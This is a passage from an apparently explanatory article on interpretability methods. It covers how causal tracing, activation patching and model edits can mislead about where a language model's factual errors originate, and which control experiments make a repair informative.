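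These edits replaced right answers with wrong ones, so the study didn't test repairs of natural errors. But if an edit at almost any layer can make GPT-J give a chosen wrong answer, causing an error at a layer doesn't show that natural errors start there. The reverse change in the sixth step of the test should therefore be no larger than the difference measured in a real error.

### Replies and later work

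Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing still shows where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where an intervention can change the answer. They suggest an edit in one layer can override information the model gathers over several others.

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found that patches that copy only one direction of an internal state can change a model's output through a pathway that the model wasn't using.

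Imagine a state with two numbers. The first differs between two prompts, but later layers ignore it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 for both prompts. The state is (1, 0) for prompt A and (−1, 0) for prompt B. Now copy A's value into B along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$(-1, 0) + \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} - \tfrac{-1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

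The second number is now 1, a value neither prompt produced, and the answer may change. Copying A's whole state into B would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged.

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small on the two-name task. A patch along one direction in an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of that direction that has no effect on later layers, the patch reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. In GPT-2 XL, similar patches changed which city the model gave for a landmark, while patching the whole MLP had almost no effect.

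They also showed that ROME edits are approximately equivalent to interventions along a single direction, so an edit could work through an unused pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. This fits Hase and colleagues' results but doesn't prove that every successful edit works this way. A 2026 survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, concludes more generally that an intervention can change the output without showing how the unmodified model computes its output.

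The link between tracing and editing also varies between models. Park and Jo found that the two had a correlation across layers of 0.98 in the diffusion model LLaDA, but only 0.33 in Dream, another diffusion model. The location that tracing finds can also depend on the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) located "Paris" at layers 12, 16 and 20 for three wordings about the Eiffel Tower, so an edit to the traced layer would have three possible targets for one fact.

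*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) directly tests whether a successful repair is evidence of where an error comes from. Wang and Veitch used Alpaca-7B and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. An established method picked out the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose outputs best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to those heads worked far better than adding one to 16 random heads, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

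Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random heads now did about as well as the chosen ones, so the chosen heads' original advantage had come largely from a poor method of editing. Both sets came close to the result of training attention throughout the model. Wang and Veitch also edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time, and five were just as effective.

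These edits are less local than they sound, because each one makes its change through the chosen heads, but its strength can depend on the output of every head in the same layer. Training towards true answers is also a very flexible intervention, as are many other repairs of factual errors, so the success of these methods is little evidence of where the errors began.

### Controls for a repair

Several controls make a successful repair more informative:

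- **Random components:** Repair the same number of randomly chosen components, with as much effort to find the best repair. If this works equally well, the result doesn't single out the suspected component.
- **Equal-sized changes:** Replace the repair with a random change of the same size, to see whether any disturbance would dislodge "Oslo".
- **Unrelated facts:** Copy in a state from a correct answer about someone else's birthplace. Also check that the real repair doesn't spoil answers about other people.
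- **A direct boost:** Raise Vienna's logit by the amount that the repair did, without changing the component. If this corrects the same errors, the repair may have done nothing more specific.
- **A patch without the answer:** Copy only the late heads' attention weights, taken from a correct answer about another person. The heads then read from "Voss" as they normally would, but "Vienna" can only come from the failing run.

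No patch of the last kind can fully test weak enrichment, because the missing information is about Clara. The nearest alternative is to amplify what the early MLPs already add in the failing run. If Vienna then rises above other cities, some of the information was there, but if every city rises equally, it was probably missing.

The controls also have to cover both directions of the test. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) ran 61 prompts through Qwen2.5-1.5B 20 times each, with some randomness in word choice. For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two right and two wrong answers. Akarlar then copied internal states between right and wrong runs of the same prompt, with 24 trials at each layer.

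At the best layer for each direction, inserting a state from a right run corrected 33.3% of wrong runs, and inserting a state from a wrong run spoiled 87.5% of right ones. Akarlar concludes that a model easily enters a wrong course but has difficulty leaving it. States from right answers to other prompts corrected only 12.5% of wrong runs, as did states from other wrong runs of the same prompt. Rerunning the prompts without inserting a state gave right answers 10.4% of the time.

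These are useful controls for the corrections, but there are none for the 87.5%. If new runs were right only 10.4% of the time, most of them presumably ended in a wrong answer, so a patch that merely disrupted a right run might spoil it just as often. The correction result is also uncertain, because 33.3% is the result from the best of 28 layers. If every layer really corrected 12.5% of runs and the layers were independent, the best one would reach at least 33.3% about 17% of the time. Choosing the layer on some prompts and testing it on others would avoid this problem.

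The design also can't identify a failed component. The two runs have the same internal states until the model randomly picks its first word, so up to that point no component had failed in only one of them. The copied states come from after that word and probably carry information about it. The experiment is therefore more about whether a model can recover from a bad start than about why the bad start was likely.

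### When two changes both correct the error

The Oslo error could also have two causes, with extraction somewhat weak and Oslo somewhat too strong. As in the earlier margin example, the right answer has a logit of 10 and its rival 8 in a comparable success. The table shows four ways to get the error and what happens when we restore either answer's logit to its normal level. Each pair gives Vienna's logit first.

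| Case | During the error | Vienna restored to 10 | Oslo returned to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a strong rival | 10, 11 | 10, 11: wrong | 10, 8: right |
| Only weak extraction | 7, 8 | 10, 8: right | 7, 8: wrong |
| Two small problems | 8.5, 9 | 10, 9: right | 8.5, 8: right |
| Two large problems | 7, 11 | 10, 11: wrong | 7, 8: wrong |

In the third case, either change corrects the error on its own, which means that weak extraction and a strong rival were both needed to cause this error. It would therefore be wrong to call one of them the real cause and the other irrelevant.

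The reverse changes confirm this. If we start from the success and either lower the right answer to 8.5 or raise the rival to 9, the right answer still wins. The error appears only when we do both. With two large problems, by contrast, neither repair works alone, but either change alone spoils a success. Testing only repairs, or only damage, would miss one of these patterns.

The order of testing can also mislead. Suppose a researcher restores Vienna in the last case, finds the answer still wrong, and leaves the repair in place because it seems harmless. Returning Oslo to 8 then corrects the answer, so the researcher blames only the rival. A researcher who started with Oslo would blame only extraction. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in automatic searches that restore one component at a time and discard those that seem to have no effect.

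These tests depend on restoring each answer to its normal level and no further. In the first case, boosting Vienna far enough above 10 would also correct the error, even though Vienna's level didn't cause it.

Two repairs can also both succeed because they act on the same causal chain. If the model has mistaken Clara for Martin, correcting her identity in the early layers should fix the answer. Replacing the output of the late heads that carry "Oslo" forwards should also fix it, even though those heads only passed on the earlier mistake. To test this, we can correct the identity while holding the late heads at the values they had during the error. If "Oslo" returns, the correction worked through those heads. If the answer stays right, the correction can also affect the answer by another route.

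Testing every combination of components isn't practical. The 96 sublayers of GPT-2 XL give 4,560 pairs and 142,880 sets of three at a single position. Mueller suggests searching step by step over sets of components and both adding and removing a suspected signal. He also notes that causes in neural networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect by itself. Recording how far a repair moves the margin therefore helps even when the answer doesn't change. Restoring Vienna in the last case improves the margin from −4 to −1, a clear sign that weak extraction contributed.

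Averages hide these differences between errors. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the average effect of an intervention over a set of prompts from whether it would have changed one particular output. Suppose two repairs each correct 40% of a model's errors. They might correct the same errors, or entirely different ones that add up to 80%. The two totals don't show how many errors had one cause and how many needed both causes to occur, so a study has to record the result of each repair for every error.
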